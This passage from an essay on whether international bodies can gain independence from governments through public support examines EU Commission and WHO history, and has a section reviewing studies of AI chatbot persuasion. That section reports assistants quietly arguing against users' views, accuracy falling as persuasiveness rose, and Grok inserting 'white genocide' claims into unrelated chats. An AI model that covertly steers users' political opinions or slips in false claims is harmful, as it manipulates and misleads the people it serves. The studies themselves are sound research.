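News of the IMF's reforms did generally raise support in Argentina, China and Turkey, but people there could expect their own countries to gain. Ghassim's respondents may have seen less benefit for themselves in the reforms they read about.

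In *Effects of Institutional Legitimation in International Organizations on Popular Legitimacy* (2022), Dellmuth and Tallberg present an earlier analysis of the conjoint experiment on invented organisations as evidence about institutional reform. Information about an organisation's procedures and performance changed confidence more than information about its power or purpose. But respondents read about these features as plain facts, rather than hearing an organisation announce that it had changed. The experiment therefore measures how much a reform might affect confidence after the hard part, which is getting people to know about it and believe in it.

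Many reforms are aimed at governments. In February 2021, the presidents of five Micronesian countries announced that they were leaving the Pacific Islands Forum because its members had ignored an understanding that the region's parts would take turns leading it. As Lenz and Schmidtke recount, the forum's chair replied with an appeal to unity and to "our Pacific ways and traditions". Most of the five stayed after the members agreed in 2022 that Micronesia would have the next turn. The appeal to shared values may have helped to keep them talking, but the agreement gave them the turn they had asked for.

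### Can AI models change people's minds?

A conversation can answer a person's doubts in a way that a press release cannot, but no secretariat could hire enough people to talk to millions of citizens one at a time. AI chatbots can hold that many conversations, and experiments have found them much more persuasive than written messages.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. In it, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom each talked to one of 19 AI models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by about 9 points. With the most persuasive combination of methods, the estimated effect was 16 points, and 27 among people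 who had disagreed at the start.

By comparison, praise from civil society groups raised confidence in international organisations by the equivalent of 3.6 points on the same scale. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the praise was a single sentence that people read, and because people may change their minds about a policy more easily than about an institution. But Hackenburg and colleagues also compared conversation with text directly, and found that talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversations' effect remained.

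The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Instructing the models to use facts and evidence worked better than instructing them to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. An organisation with a good record would have plenty of facts to offer. A chatbot that described the fall in measles, and then answered a father's questions about side effects, would be using the approach that worked best in this experiment.

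The researchers rated 81 per cent of the models' 466,769 claims as accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as the models became more persuasive. In one version of GPT-4o, it was 62 per cent when the model was told to use facts and evidence, and 78 per cent when it was given other instructions. Inventing evidence did not seem to help, since a model told to do so was no more persuasive. An honest organisation would therefore not necessarily be at a disadvantage, but it would have to prevent its chatbot from making false claims, which opponents could use against it.

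In the same month, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) published *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* in *Nature*. They tested AI models that argued for a leading candidate in the 2024 American, 2025 Canadian and 2025 Polish elections. The effects were larger than those researchers usually find for video advertisements, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that more than 2,000 people took part in the American experiment. About six minutes with a model that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The models' accuracy was again uneven, and Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that models were less accurate when supporting right-wing positions.

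More recent work suggests that AI can be more persuasive than skilled people and can affect behaviour as well as opinion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. It found that AI was more persuasive than the experts. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour, such as signing a petition. The effect on behaviour matters here because the substitution claim depends on supporters who act.

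### How much persuasion happens in ordinary use?

In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to have a political conversation. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the election study also knew the AI would try to persuade them. Someone who opens a chatbot to plan a holiday may never mention politics.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built an AI assistant to test persuasion in everyday use. Participants first used it for four weeks to get to know it, and the researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever this fit naturally into the conversation. The other users had an ordinary assistant, and at the end some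 of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the quiet persuasion would have shifted support by an estimated 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

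One reason is that the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it, 40 per cent of the first group never saw basic income mentioned. But users whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for the subject heard the arguments more than twice as often as those with few, and were no more persuaded. A passing remark in a conversation about household bills is also much weaker than a sustained argument.

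Users were also more likely to see the assistant as biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These effects were small, and over the eight weeks they used and trusted the assistant about as much as other people did. A less restrained operator would probably be easier to catch. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the press soon reported it.

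An organisation could avoid this problem by arguing openly, but then it would need people to choose to listen. Suppose an open conversation about the vaccine programme shifts support by 21 points, as in the experiment, but only one user in twenty has one. Average support among all users then rises by about 1 point, no more than with the quiet method. The real share may be lower than one in twenty. In a week of September 2026, only about 5.75 per cent of American conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and presumably few of those concerned an international organisation. People who raise such subjects are also likely to have firm opinions already.

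### An AI that speaks for its own operator

These studies did not test the situation that matters most for the substitution claim, in which an organisation uses its own AI to make its case to people who know who runs the AI and can also ask rival systems. The models in the experiments generated arguments about policies and candidates, not about whether their own operator deserved more power.

The results on self-praise give some reason to expect people to discount what such an AI says. Velez and colleagues also cite research in which language models became less persuasive when people thought them politically biased, and an organisation's own chatbot would invite that suspicion from the start. But a chatbot could give figures, name independent sources and answer objections, whereas a sentence saying that an organisation "prides itself" on something gives the reader no evidence. If people judge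 the evidence more than the speaker, the chatbot could persuade them even though the sentence did not.

Familiarity might also help. Users' trust in Velez and colleagues' assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale over the first four weeks. The quiet arguments had somewhat more effect on users who trusted the assistant than on those who did not, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Four weeks is also short compared with the years people might spend with an assistant that helps them work, study and look after their health.

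Rival systems could cancel much of the advantage. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but each person who talked to a chatbot used only one, so the study did not test the models against each other. An organisation's opponents would not need a very advanced system either. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small model that anyone can download and added a second model that chose the most persuasive of several replies. This raised its effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. A government or a political party could do the same. If the two sides' arguments offset each other, as attacks and replies generally did in Ghassim's experiments, public opinion would end up about where it began.

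## Did the European Commission gain independence by appealing to citizens?

The European Commission has probably tried harder than any other international secretariat to win over citizens directly. As the EU's executive, it proposes nearly all EU laws, manages the budget and takes governments to court when they break the rules. The Council of national ministers and the European Parliament decide whether its proposals become law. Since 1958, several Commission presidents have believed the public supported them against particular governments, so the Commission's history is a good place to look for cases where popularity gave a secretariat independence from its member states.

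### Haas and the shift of loyalties

In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), the political scientist Ernst Haas predicted that European institutions would win support by being useful. He had studied the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six countries had jointly run their coal and steel industries since 1952. Haas defined political integration as a process in which political actors "shift their loyalties, expectations and political activities" towards a new centre.

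The process starts with self-interest. A steelmaker that sells across the border wants lower rail charges in the neighbouring country and finds that European officials can do more about them than its own minister, so it starts to lobby those officials. Unions follow because the officials make the decisions, and before long both groups want the officials to have powers over transport as well. Haas was thinking mainly of parties, unions and business associations, and gave ordinary citizens a much smaller role. He also thought people could acquire a European loyalty without giving up their national one.

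Haas's claim is narrower and more plausible than the idea that a popular organisation can outweigh governments. A trade association has staff, money and members who may vote as it advises, none of which comes with mild approval in opinion polls.

### Hallstein's gamble

By 1965, French farmers looked like a group of this kind. The coal and steel countries had founded the European Economic Community (EEC) in 1958, and its common agricultural policy promised farmers protected prices and a market for their surpluses. France stood to gain the most. The governments had not yet agreed how to pay for the policy and had asked the Commission for proposals by 1 April.

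Walter Hallstein, the German lawyer and diplomat who led the Commission, used the opportunity to ask for much more. Bajon reconstructs the plan from the Commission's archives in *The European Commissioners and the Empty Chair Crisis of 1965-66*. Revenue from levies on imported food and, in stages, from customs duties would go to the Community instead of national treasuries. The European Parliament, whose members still came from national parliaments, would gain power over the budget. Its amendments would stand if the Commission and two of the six governments supported them. With Belgium and Luxembourg on its side, the Commission could have overruled France, West Germany, Italy and the Netherlands.

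Hallstein's office expected French voters to stop their president, Charles de Gaulle, from blocking the plan. De Gaulle faced a direct presidential election that December. Karl-Heinz Narjes, the head of the office, wrote to Hallstein in May that most French people would see a break with the Community as contrary to French interests, and that de Gaulle would not get away with one in an election year. The office was deliberately using the indirect pathway, relying on a government's own voters to make refusal too politically risky.

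The Commission also made its plan public. In early March, the French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, had warned Narjes that France would discuss the Parliament's powers only discreetly. On 24 March, the day after a leak to the press, Hallstein outlined the plan to the European Parliament without consulting the governments. De Gaulle complained that Hallstein had acted like a head of state (Deschamps, 1997, *The 'empty chair' policy*).

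The talks on farm finance broke down at the end of June. On 1 July, France recalled its permanent representative from Brussels and announced that it would not take its seat in the Council. Hallstein had misjudged the other governments as well. His office hoped that the West German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, would support the plan, but never asked him for a clear statement.

Andrew Moravcsik's *De Gaulle Between Grain and Grandeur, Part 2* (2000) lists France's demands at the time, many of which concerned the Commission's dealings with the public. France wanted the Commission to give up its information service, stop criticising members' policies in public, stop mobilising groups inside member countries, and show its proposals to governments before publicising them. France also wanted a veto whenever a country believed its vital interests were at stake. Under the treaty, the Council was about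 to take many more decisions by majority vote.

The six governments settled the dispute in Luxembourg in January 1966. France declared that, where very important interests were at stake, discussion had to continue until everyone agreed. The other five did not accept this, and the Luxembourg Compromise only recorded the disagreement. The treaty did not change, but an unofficial "veto culture", in Bajon's phrase, lasted into the 1980s. The ministers also asked the Commission to consult governments before making important proposals, and to keep those proposals private until governments had received them. Hallstein's plan had failed, and he left in 1967 after the governments offered him only a few more months in office.

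### What the farm vote achieved

Hallstein lost, but Narjes had been partly right about the voters. In July, The Spectator (1965) argued that the dispute favoured de Gaulle, since he could tell farmers he had tried everything and ask the country to choose between France and Brussels. The farmers did not accept this, and their main union, which normally kept out of party politics, recommended that its five million members vote against him. In the first round, de Gaulle took only 44 per cent, while Jean Lecanuet, a pro-European Christian Democrat, took more than 15 per cent and did especially well in rural areas.

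The first-round result shook de Gaulle so badly that he considered resigning. He won the second round with 55 per cent, but *Time* magazine observed that he had created his first lasting opposition. Soon afterwards he told his ministers that the Common Market had alarmed the farmers. Edgar Faure became agriculture minister with the job of winning back "a million-and-a-half rural votes". De Gaulle had fallen about 1.3 million votes short of a first-round majority, so that many rural votes could have spared him the second round.

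Moravcsik considers the farm vote a major reason de Gaulle then settled for so little. De Gaulle had wanted to abolish majority voting and take away the Commission's exclusive right to propose laws, and he achieved neither. The voting rules remained in the treaty, and governments applied and strengthened them in the Single European Act of 1986. Here the people who benefited from an international body restrained a powerful government, which supporters of the International Criminal Court in Kenya could not do. French farmers had a strong union and their incomes were at stake.

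Other things restrained de Gaulle too. The remaining five governments were close to doing business without France and signalled that they might turn to Britain. French officials had assured their partners from the start that France saw no alternative to membership. These officials kept attending committees on existing policies, and France cut its tariffs on schedule during the boycott.

More importantly, the farmers were defending their market, not the Commission. They feared for the agricultural policy, which governments had already agreed to, and gave Hallstein's budget plans no comparable support. The French government could also win them back through its own decisions. Faure raised milk and beef prices and removed a tax on wheat.

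Most of what Hallstein had wanted came later, with the governments' consent. In 1970, the year after de Gaulle left office, they agreed to give the Community its own revenue, and treaties of 1970 and 1975 gave the Parliament powers over the budget. In a new 1968 preface to his book, Haas conceded that he had underestimated leaders like de Gaulle, who put national purpose above economic gain. Moravcsik thinks de Gaulle cared more about the price of wheat than Haas's account suggests. If so, Haas was right that economic interests would hold the Community together, but wrong to expect them to move loyalty or power to Brussels.

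### From indifference to opposition

Few citizens paid much attention to the Community in these years. Leon Lindberg and Stuart Scheingold called the public mood a "permissive consensus" in *Europe's Would-Be Polity* (1970). Most people vaguely approved of European integration and hardly anyone voted on it, so leaders could negotiate more or less as they liked. The Commission did well under these conditions, and in the 1980s, under Jacques Delors, it drew up the programme for the single market and helped prepare the way for the euro. But its freedom depended on people's lack of interest, which also meant that it could not use voters to put pressure on governments.

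Citizens began to pay attention in 1992, when Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which created the EU and set out the path to a single currency. French voters approved it by only 51 per cent to 49. Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks described the new situation as a "constraining dissensus" in *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration* (2009). When interest groups dominated European politics, economic gains and losses mattered most. Elections and referendums made national identity matter too, and parties of the nationalist right were best placed to exploit it. Leaders who negotiated in Brussels now had to consider whether they could defend the result at home.

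Public attention is risky for a secretariat that wants to bypass governments, because a campaign may mobilise its opponents as well as its supporters.

### What citizens asked for and what governments allowed

The Commission has measured public opinion regularly since the 1970s through Eurobarometer, a survey of all member countries. Its founder, Jacques-René Rabier, had earlier run the information service that de Gaulle wanted to close. The survey lets the Commission tell governments what their citizens want, but governments can ignore the results. In spring 2026, 81 per cent of respondents backed a common defence and security policy, according to The Brussels Times' *Survey shows record support for EU membership as security threats grow*. Support has usually been above 70 per cent since the 1990s, but governments still take nearly all decisions on defence policy unanimously.

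In 2005, 55 per cent of French voters and 62 per cent of Dutch voters rejected a proposed EU constitution. The Commission responded that October with Plan D, for "democracy, dialogue and debate", which funded public discussions across the EU. In one project, about 1,800 citizens from every member country met in 2007 and asked, among other things, for a larger EU role in social policy. Governments were meanwhile negotiating the Lisbon Treaty, which kept most of the rejected constitution and left social policy largely under national control.

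Only Ireland held a referendum on the new treaty, and Irish voters rejected it in 2008. Governments then promised that every country would keep its own commissioner, and Irish voters approved the treaty in 2009. They won this concession because their refusal legally blocked the treaty, a power that the citizens in the Plan D discussions did not have, even though they came from every country in the EU.

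The Lisbon Treaty also created the European citizens' initiative. If a million people from at least a quarter of the member countries sign a request for a new law, the Commission must consider it, but may decline. Right2Water, the first initiative to reach the threshold, collected more than 1.6 million valid signatures. Its organisers wanted EU law to recognise water as a human right and protect water services from market rules. The Commission proposed new drinking-water rules in 2018, and governments and the Parliament adopted them in 2020. The rules require countries to improve access for vulnerable people, but do not create a human right to water or prevent privatisation.

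The Commission itself delayed another initiative, End the Cage Age, in which about 1.4 million people asked for an end to cages in farming. In 2021 the Commission promised to propose a law by the end of 2023, but it missed that deadline, so governments had no proposal to vote on.

The Conference on the Future of Europe, which ran from May 2021 to May 2022, was the most ambitious attempt to involve citizens. The EU's institutions chose 800 people at random, divided them into four panels and brought some of them together with politicians, and this group agreed on 49 proposals containing more than 300 measures. Several would have moved power away from governments, for example by replacing most unanimous votes with majority ones and by making health a responsibility that the EU shares with its members.

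On the day the conference ended, 13 governments published a statement against "premature" attempts to change the treaties. The Parliament formally asked for a convention to revise them, but the governments have not called one. They were more willing to accept the large majority of the conference's measures, which the existing treaties already allowed.

The Commission now convenes citizens' panels before some of its major proposals. The first, in 2022 and 2023, brought together about 150 people to discuss food waste and made 23 recommendations, covering areas such as food donation, education and cooperation between companies. The Commission was already preparing a law on food waste, and proposed that countries cut it by 30 per cent per person in shops, restaurants and homes, and by 10 per cent in food processing, by 2030. The Parliament wanted higher targets, but the final law of 2025 kept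 the Commission's figures. A panel can give the Commission ideas and a useful argument, but it doesn't add to the Commission's legal power if governments say no.

### Lead candidates for the presidency

An election might give the Commission a stronger claim to speak for citizens than a panel of 150 people. Under the Lisbon Treaty, national leaders must take the European Parliament elections into account when they nominate the Commission's president, and the Parliament then accepts or rejects the nominee. Before the 2014 elections, the main European parties each named a lead candidate. They argued that leaders should nominate the candidate whose party won the most seats, or whoever could win a majority in the Parliament.

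| | 2014 | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead candidate of the largest party | Jean-Claude Juncker | Manfred Weber | Ursula von der Leyen |
| Leaders' nominee | Juncker | Von der Leyen | Von der Leyen |
| Turnout | 42.6% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| Votes in Parliament (votes needed) | 422 (376) | 383 (374) | 401 (360) |

The system put pressure on governments in 2014. Several leaders had doubts about Juncker, including the German chancellor, Angela Merkel. She came out clearly for him after the German press and politicians accused her of ignoring the voters. Only the British and Hungarian prime ministers voted against him. But the Parliament's main parties had united behind Juncker and could have rejected anyone else, so it is hard to say how much the leaders feared public opinion and how much they feared a rejection by Parliament.

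The next election, in 2019, suggests that a united Parliament mattered more than high turnout. Turnout rose by eight percentage points, which should have strengthened the claim of the winning candidate, Weber. But the French president, Emmanuel Macron, opposed him, the Parliament did not unite behind him, and national leaders chose von der Leyen, the German defence minister, who had not been a candidate. The Parliament accepted her by nine votes. In 2024, she was both the lead candidate of the largest party and the choice of most national leaders, so that election did not test whether voters could impose a president whom governments disliked.

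### The euro crisis as a test of results

The hardest test of output legitimacy in the EU came after 2009, when Greece, Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Cyprus needed financial help. The Commission, the European Central Bank and the IMF negotiated spending cuts and changes to pensions and wages in return for loans, mostly from other European governments. The euro survived, but unemployment in Greece and Spain passed 25 per cent.

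The Commission gained power while public trust in the EU fell, which suggests that a secretariat's power does not depend on its popularity. According to Eurobarometer, trust in the EU fell from 57 per cent in spring 2007 to 31 per cent in spring 2012. Under laws that governments and the Parliament adopted in 2011, when the Commission recommends financial penalties against a euro country with excessive deficits, they take effect unless a large majority of governments votes to stop them. In 2013, the Commission also gained the right to examine euro countries' draft budgets before national parliaments adopted them. Governments gave it these powers because they did not trust each other to keep the rules.

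Greek voters tried to put public pressure on the creditors in July 2015, when 61 per cent of them rejected the terms of a new loan in a referendum. Their government accepted similar or harsher terms about a week later, because the banks were closed and the other euro governments controlled the money. Many of those governments' own voters did not want to lend any more.

The crisis damaged opinion of the EU more in some countries than in others. The European Commission's *Standard Eurobarometer 105* (2026) found that only 36 per cent of Greeks trusted the EU, and Greece was the one country where more people had a negative image of it than a positive or neutral one. But Portugal, which also received a bailout, had the highest trust in the EU, at 79 per cent. In Ireland, 64 per cent had a positive image of it. Greece's economy shrank by about a quarter and took far longer to recover, so economic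 results may explain part of the difference.

Support for the euro has reached 74 per cent across the EU and 82 per cent in the countries that use it. In Slovenia, 92 per cent support the currency, but only 39 per cent trust the EU. Many Slovenes evidently value one of the EU's largest achievements without trusting the institutions behind it. Similarly, news of the Federal Reserve's performance increased support for its policies but not trust in the bank.

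Some theorists concluded that results could not justify this much power. Schmidt reports that Scharpf, who had thought the EU must rely mainly on its output for legitimacy, increasingly doubted that it could. *Measuring democratic legitimacy within regional organizations* (2024) argues that good results could make up for weak participation only while regional organizations had little authority. Once they intervene deeply in national affairs, people need a say. The cuts to pensions and wages during the euro crisis were such interventions.

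### Buying vaccines together

Buying Covid-19 vaccines gave the Commission a better opportunity to win support. In June 2020, governments asked it to negotiate with manufacturers on behalf of all 27 countries and agreed not to hold competing talks with the same companies. France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands had already begun to negotiate as a group, and smaller countries feared they would have to wait. National representatives sat on the board that supervised the contracts.

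Vaccination in the EU started slowly. AstraZeneca delivered far fewer doses than it had promised in early 2021, and national politicians blamed the Commission. By the end of March, nearly half of the British population had received a first dose, compared with roughly one in eight people in the EU. Deliveries then rose quickly, and by the end of August, 70 per cent of adults in the EU were fully vaccinated. Small countries had received doses at the same time as large ones, although many people in Bulgaria and Romania did not want them.

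Trust in the EU barely tracked these events. It had risen from 43 per cent in summer 2020 to 49 per cent in February and March 2021, when vaccines were scarcest. It stayed at 49 per cent that summer and was 47 per cent early in 2022, after most adults had been vaccinated. The earlier rise may be partly due to the €750 billion recovery fund that governments agreed in July 2020. Trust might have fallen without the vaccines, so these figures cannot show that the programme had no effect, but they do rule out a large and lasting rise in trust after the rollout.

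The way the Commission bought the vaccines caused trouble for years. Von der Leyen had exchanged text messages with the head of Pfizer before a contract for up to 1.8 billion doses, and the Commission did not produce them when a journalist asked. In May 2025, the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had not given a credible explanation. That July, four years after the vaccines had arrived, opponents in the Parliament cited the affair when they tried to remove the whole Commission, but they lost by 360 votes to 175.

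The programme led to modest new powers. The Commission set up a department to prepare for health emergencies, and governments agreed on rules for buying medical supplies jointly in a future crisis, though governments would have to activate those rules. Just after the vaccination campaign, citizens at the Conference on the Future of Europe asked for health to become a shared responsibility, but governments did not make it one.

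### How popular is the EU now?

The EU is more popular than most of the governments that control it. In March and April 2026, 51 per cent of its citizens trusted the EU and 37 per cent trusted their national government. Trust in the Commission was also 51 per cent, one point below its record high. In France, only 38 per cent trusted the EU, but just 21 per cent trusted the government. A separate survey for the European Parliament in April and May found that 59 per cent were satisfied with the way democracy works in the EU, equalling the record high (Europe Direct, *EU-wide survey*, 2026).

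EU institutions commission the Eurobarometer surveys. The German researchers Martin Höpner and Bojan Jurczyk argued in 2015 that some of the questions steer people towards favourable answers. Other polls show more pessimism. *Európania strácajú vieru v Úniu* (Sládek 2026) reports a September poll by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, in which seven in ten people took a negative view of developments in the EU. About 74 per cent doubted that Europe would cope well with its security and economic challenges. In the spring Eurobarometer, by contrast, 60 per cent were optimistic about the EU's future. The polls asked different questions several months apart, so both could be right.

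Most people in the September poll did not want less EU, despite their low opinion of its prospects. That looks more like Easton's diffuse support than a reward for recent results. It may protect the EU against governments that want to leave or dismantle it, but it does not help the Commission much in ordinary disputes. Governments have kept their vetoes over treaties, taxes and most foreign policy, even though Eurobarometer has found the EU more trusted than national governments for about two decades, including at the worst point of the euro crisis.

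### Where the Commission's powers came from

The Commission does have real independence, and most of it has a clear legal origin.

| Power or gain | Source | Part played by public opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Fining companies and banning state aid | Treaty of Rome (1957) and later laws | Very little |
| EU law that people can enforce in national courts | Court rulings of 1963 and 1964 | None that is visible |
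| Survival of majority voting after 1965 | Existing treaty | French farmers helped to protect it |
| Stronger control of national budgets | Laws of 2011 and 2013 | Trust in the EU was very low |
| A president some leaders did not want (2014) | Parliament's right to reject nominees | Some, through press and party pressure |
| Joint vaccine purchase | Agreement of all 27 governments | Urgent demand for vaccines, not for a stronger Commission |

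Court rulings helped the Commission more than any publicity campaign did. In 1963, in a case the Dutch transport company Van Gend en Loos had brought over a customs duty, the European Court of Justice decided that people and firms could rely on the treaty directly in national courts. A year later, the Court ruled that Community law took priority over national law. Governments had not written either principle into the treaty, and some had argued against them in court. National judges gradually accepted both principles, with almost no public debate.

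These legal powers can work even when a government and many of its citizens object. In 2016, the Commission ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple, because it considered Apple's tax treatment an illegal subsidy. The Irish government went to court to avoid taking the money, lost in 2024, and collected the tax. The Commission did not need to persuade Irish voters, because Ireland had accepted the treaty and the authority of the EU's court.

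Legal authority also has limits when governments refuse to comply. In September 2015, during the refugee crisis, governments voted by majority to adopt the Commission's plan to move 120,000 asylum seekers out of Italy and Greece, in addition to the 40,000 they had already agreed to move. Hungary, Slovakia, Czechia and Romania voted against the plan. The Court upheld the decision in 2017 and later ruled that Poland, Hungary and Czechia had broken their obligations. By then the scheme had expired, with about 35,000 people moved.

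## Did health achievements free the World Health Organization from its members?

WHO led the campaign that ended smallpox, a disease that killed perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century. That achievement seems more likely to inspire public loyalty than the single market, which few people have strong feelings about. If a medical success can win an international organisation enough public support to resist governments, there should be signs of it in WHO's history after 1980.

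### Who ended smallpox?

WHO's members voted to eradicate smallpox in 1959, on a Soviet proposal, but *Smallpox Eradication* recounts that for eight years the organisation received few staff and little money for the work. Members had some reason to hesitate, since WHO was already trying to eradicate malaria, which took at least a fifth of its funds in the 1960s and was going badly. In the interview *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*, D. A. Henderson, the American doctor who ran the smallpox programme from 1967, recalled that WHO's Director-General, Marcelino Candau, doubted that anyone could eradicate a disease. In 1966, members passed the budget for an intensified campaign by two votes.

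Henderson's teams concentrated on finding outbreaks and vaccinating the people around them, which took far less vaccine than trying to reach everyone. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the Health Assembly declared the world free of smallpox in May 1980. The campaign cost about $300 million from 1967 on, and the affected countries paid roughly two thirds of it. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* quotes Henderson's view that most of them spent little more than they had already been spending to control the disease. WHO supplied strategy, coordination and a fairly small number of experts, who could work only where governments let them in.

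### What WHO gained from it

The members did not reward WHO with more money. In 1982, the Assembly froze WHO's regular budget, which comes from the dues every member has to pay. In a 2006 article on WHO's changing role, the historians Theodore Brown, Marcos Cueto and Elizabeth Fee describe the growth of voluntary contributions. These had paid for about a fifth of WHO's spending in the 1970s. By 1986–87, they had reached $437 million, against a regular budget of $543 million, and in the early 1990s they overtook it.

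Donors usually earmark voluntary money for a particular disease or project. A government that is outvoted in the Assembly, where each member has one vote, can still get its way by funding only the programmes it likes. WHO therefore became more dependent on its richest members in the decade after its greatest success.

The smallpox campaign did not bring in much money for related work either. The idea of using the same methods to deliver other vaccines led to a new immunisation programme in 1974, but *The past, present, and future of immunization in the Americas* reports that members did not give it enough resources. In 1977, the year of the last smallpox case, the next Director-General, Halfdan Mahler, found $1 million for it in the regular budget. When WHO and its partners started a campaign against polio in 1988, Henderson was among its critics. According to *Some lessons for malaria from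 the Global Polio Eradication Initiative*, he feared it would draw attention away from routine immunisation and the health of mothers and newborn babies.

Even on smallpox, where its record was strongest, WHO could not decide what happened to the remaining virus, because two governments could refuse to destroy it. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, hold the last known stocks. In 1996, the Assembly recommended destroying the stocks in June 1999. The American and Russian governments wanted to keep them for research, and the Assembly has put off the destruction ever since.

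Eradicating smallpox may still have helped WHO. Donors were squeezing the budgets of most United Nations bodies in the 1980s, and WHO might have done worse without that success. There was also little polling about WHO at the time, so we don't know how popular it was in 1980. But eradication seems a poor way to build a following, because it removes the threat that gave people a reason to defend the programme, and nobody under about 45 has lived in a world with smallpox.

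Governments can also claim credit for WHO's health achievements. In *US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*, the US health department (HHS) lists smallpox among the eradication efforts that the United States drove. In a statement regretting the US withdrawal, WHO (2026) also thanked the United States for its part in ending the disease.

### Baby milk and cheap medicines

Under Mahler, WHO also publicly challenged large companies, which won it committed allies. Campaigners had accused Nestlé and other manufacturers of persuading mothers in poor countries to give up breastfeeding for formula, which many then mixed with dirty water. An American boycott of Nestlé began in 1977. Two years later, WHO and UNICEF invited campaigners to join governments and manufacturers at a meeting on infant feeding, and several of the campaign groups then founded a network that still monitors the companies.

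In May 1981, the World Health Assembly voted 118 to 1, with three abstentions, to adopt a code against advertising infant formula to the public or giving mothers free samples. The United States cast the only vote against, objecting to the restrictions on trade and free speech. Two senior American aid officials resigned over their government's vote, and both houses of Congress criticised it by large majorities. This was about as much public support as WHO has ever had against a powerful member, but the Reagan administration did not change its position.

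The boycott had more effect on Nestlé, which agreed in 1984 to follow the code. Shoppers could hurt the company by buying another brand of coffee, without waiting for governments. But the code was only a recommendation, partly because its supporters had hoped to win American votes, so it had legal force only where governments put it into law. By 2024, about three quarters of WHO's members had done so at least in part.

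The dispute over medicines followed a similar course. In 1977, WHO published a list of about 200 essential medicines that every health system should have, most of them cheap and out of patent. Consumer groups and poorer countries liked the list, but drug companies saw it as a threat to their branded products. In 1985, the US Congress cut the American share of United Nations agencies' budgets from 25 to 20 per cent until large contributors got more say over spending. The US government then withheld much of what it owed WHO. Brown and colleagues attribute this partly to the industry's dislike of the medicines programme, though the industry's influence is hard to judge because the cut applied to other agencies too.

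WHO kept its list of essential medicines even though the United States, its largest contributor, disliked the policy, and most countries now have a list of their own. But the secretariat had the votes of most other governments, and voluntary contributions from several European governments paid for much of the medicines programme. Campaigners provided expertise and publicity but could not replace the missing American dues.

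### Acting without permission during SARS

WHO's boldest use of its independence came in 2003. A new and often fatal lung disease, later named SARS, had been spreading in China's Guangdong province since November 2002, and the Chinese government had told WHO little about it. WHO picked up rumours from doctors' email lists and a Canadian system that searched news reports. It issued a global alert on 12 March. On 2 April, it advised people to postpone inessential travel to Guangdong and Hong Kong, and three weeks later it added Beijing, Shanxi province and Toronto.

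The affected governments had not agreed to WHO's travel warnings, and no rule clearly allowed them. The International Health Regulations, the treaty on controlling the spread of disease, then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The Director-General, Gro Harlem Brundtland, also publicly criticised China for not letting WHO in sooner. Visitor numbers in Hong Kong fell by about two thirds. Canadian politicians were furious about the Toronto warning and sent a delegation to Geneva. WHO withdrew the warning after a week, saying that the outbreak in Toronto had improved.

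WHO's expertise explains why the warnings worked better than public trust does. Travellers obeyed them without waiting for their governments, much as shoppers had joined the boycott of Nestlé, but people did not need much affection for WHO to avoid a city with a deadly disease. Many would have stayed at home after watching the news. Laboratories in the network WHO organised identified the virus within weeks, and airlines and employers had no better source of advice. Brundtland, a former Norwegian prime minister, had already decided not to seek a second term, so she did not need China's vote.

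Other governments accepted what WHO had done, and the change lasted, because nearly all of them wanted to know about outbreaks abroad, even if they would have preferred to keep quiet about their own. In May 2003, during the epidemic, the Assembly backed WHO's use of unofficial reports. In 2005, members rewrote the Regulations. The Director-General can now ask a government to verify a rumour, share the information with other countries if that government will not cooperate, and declare an international emergency over its objections after consulting experts.

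The political scientists Tine Hanrieder and Christian Kreuder-Sonnen argued in 2014 that these rules made the improvised powers of 2003 permanent. SARS is therefore the best evidence that a secretariat can gain authority by acting first and winning approval later. But the approval that counted came from governments, and they limited WHO's authority. Its recommendations are not binding, and its staff need a government's permission to enter a country.

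Those limits mattered when Covid-19 appeared. WHO had more formal authority than in 2003 but used it more cautiously. In January 2020, it publicly praised China's openness, while recordings obtained by the Associated Press showed its officials complaining privately about how little China was telling them. They needed Chinese data and permission to visit. On 30 January, WHO declared an emergency and advised against travel restrictions, but most governments then imposed them.

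### How much did people trust WHO during Covid-19?

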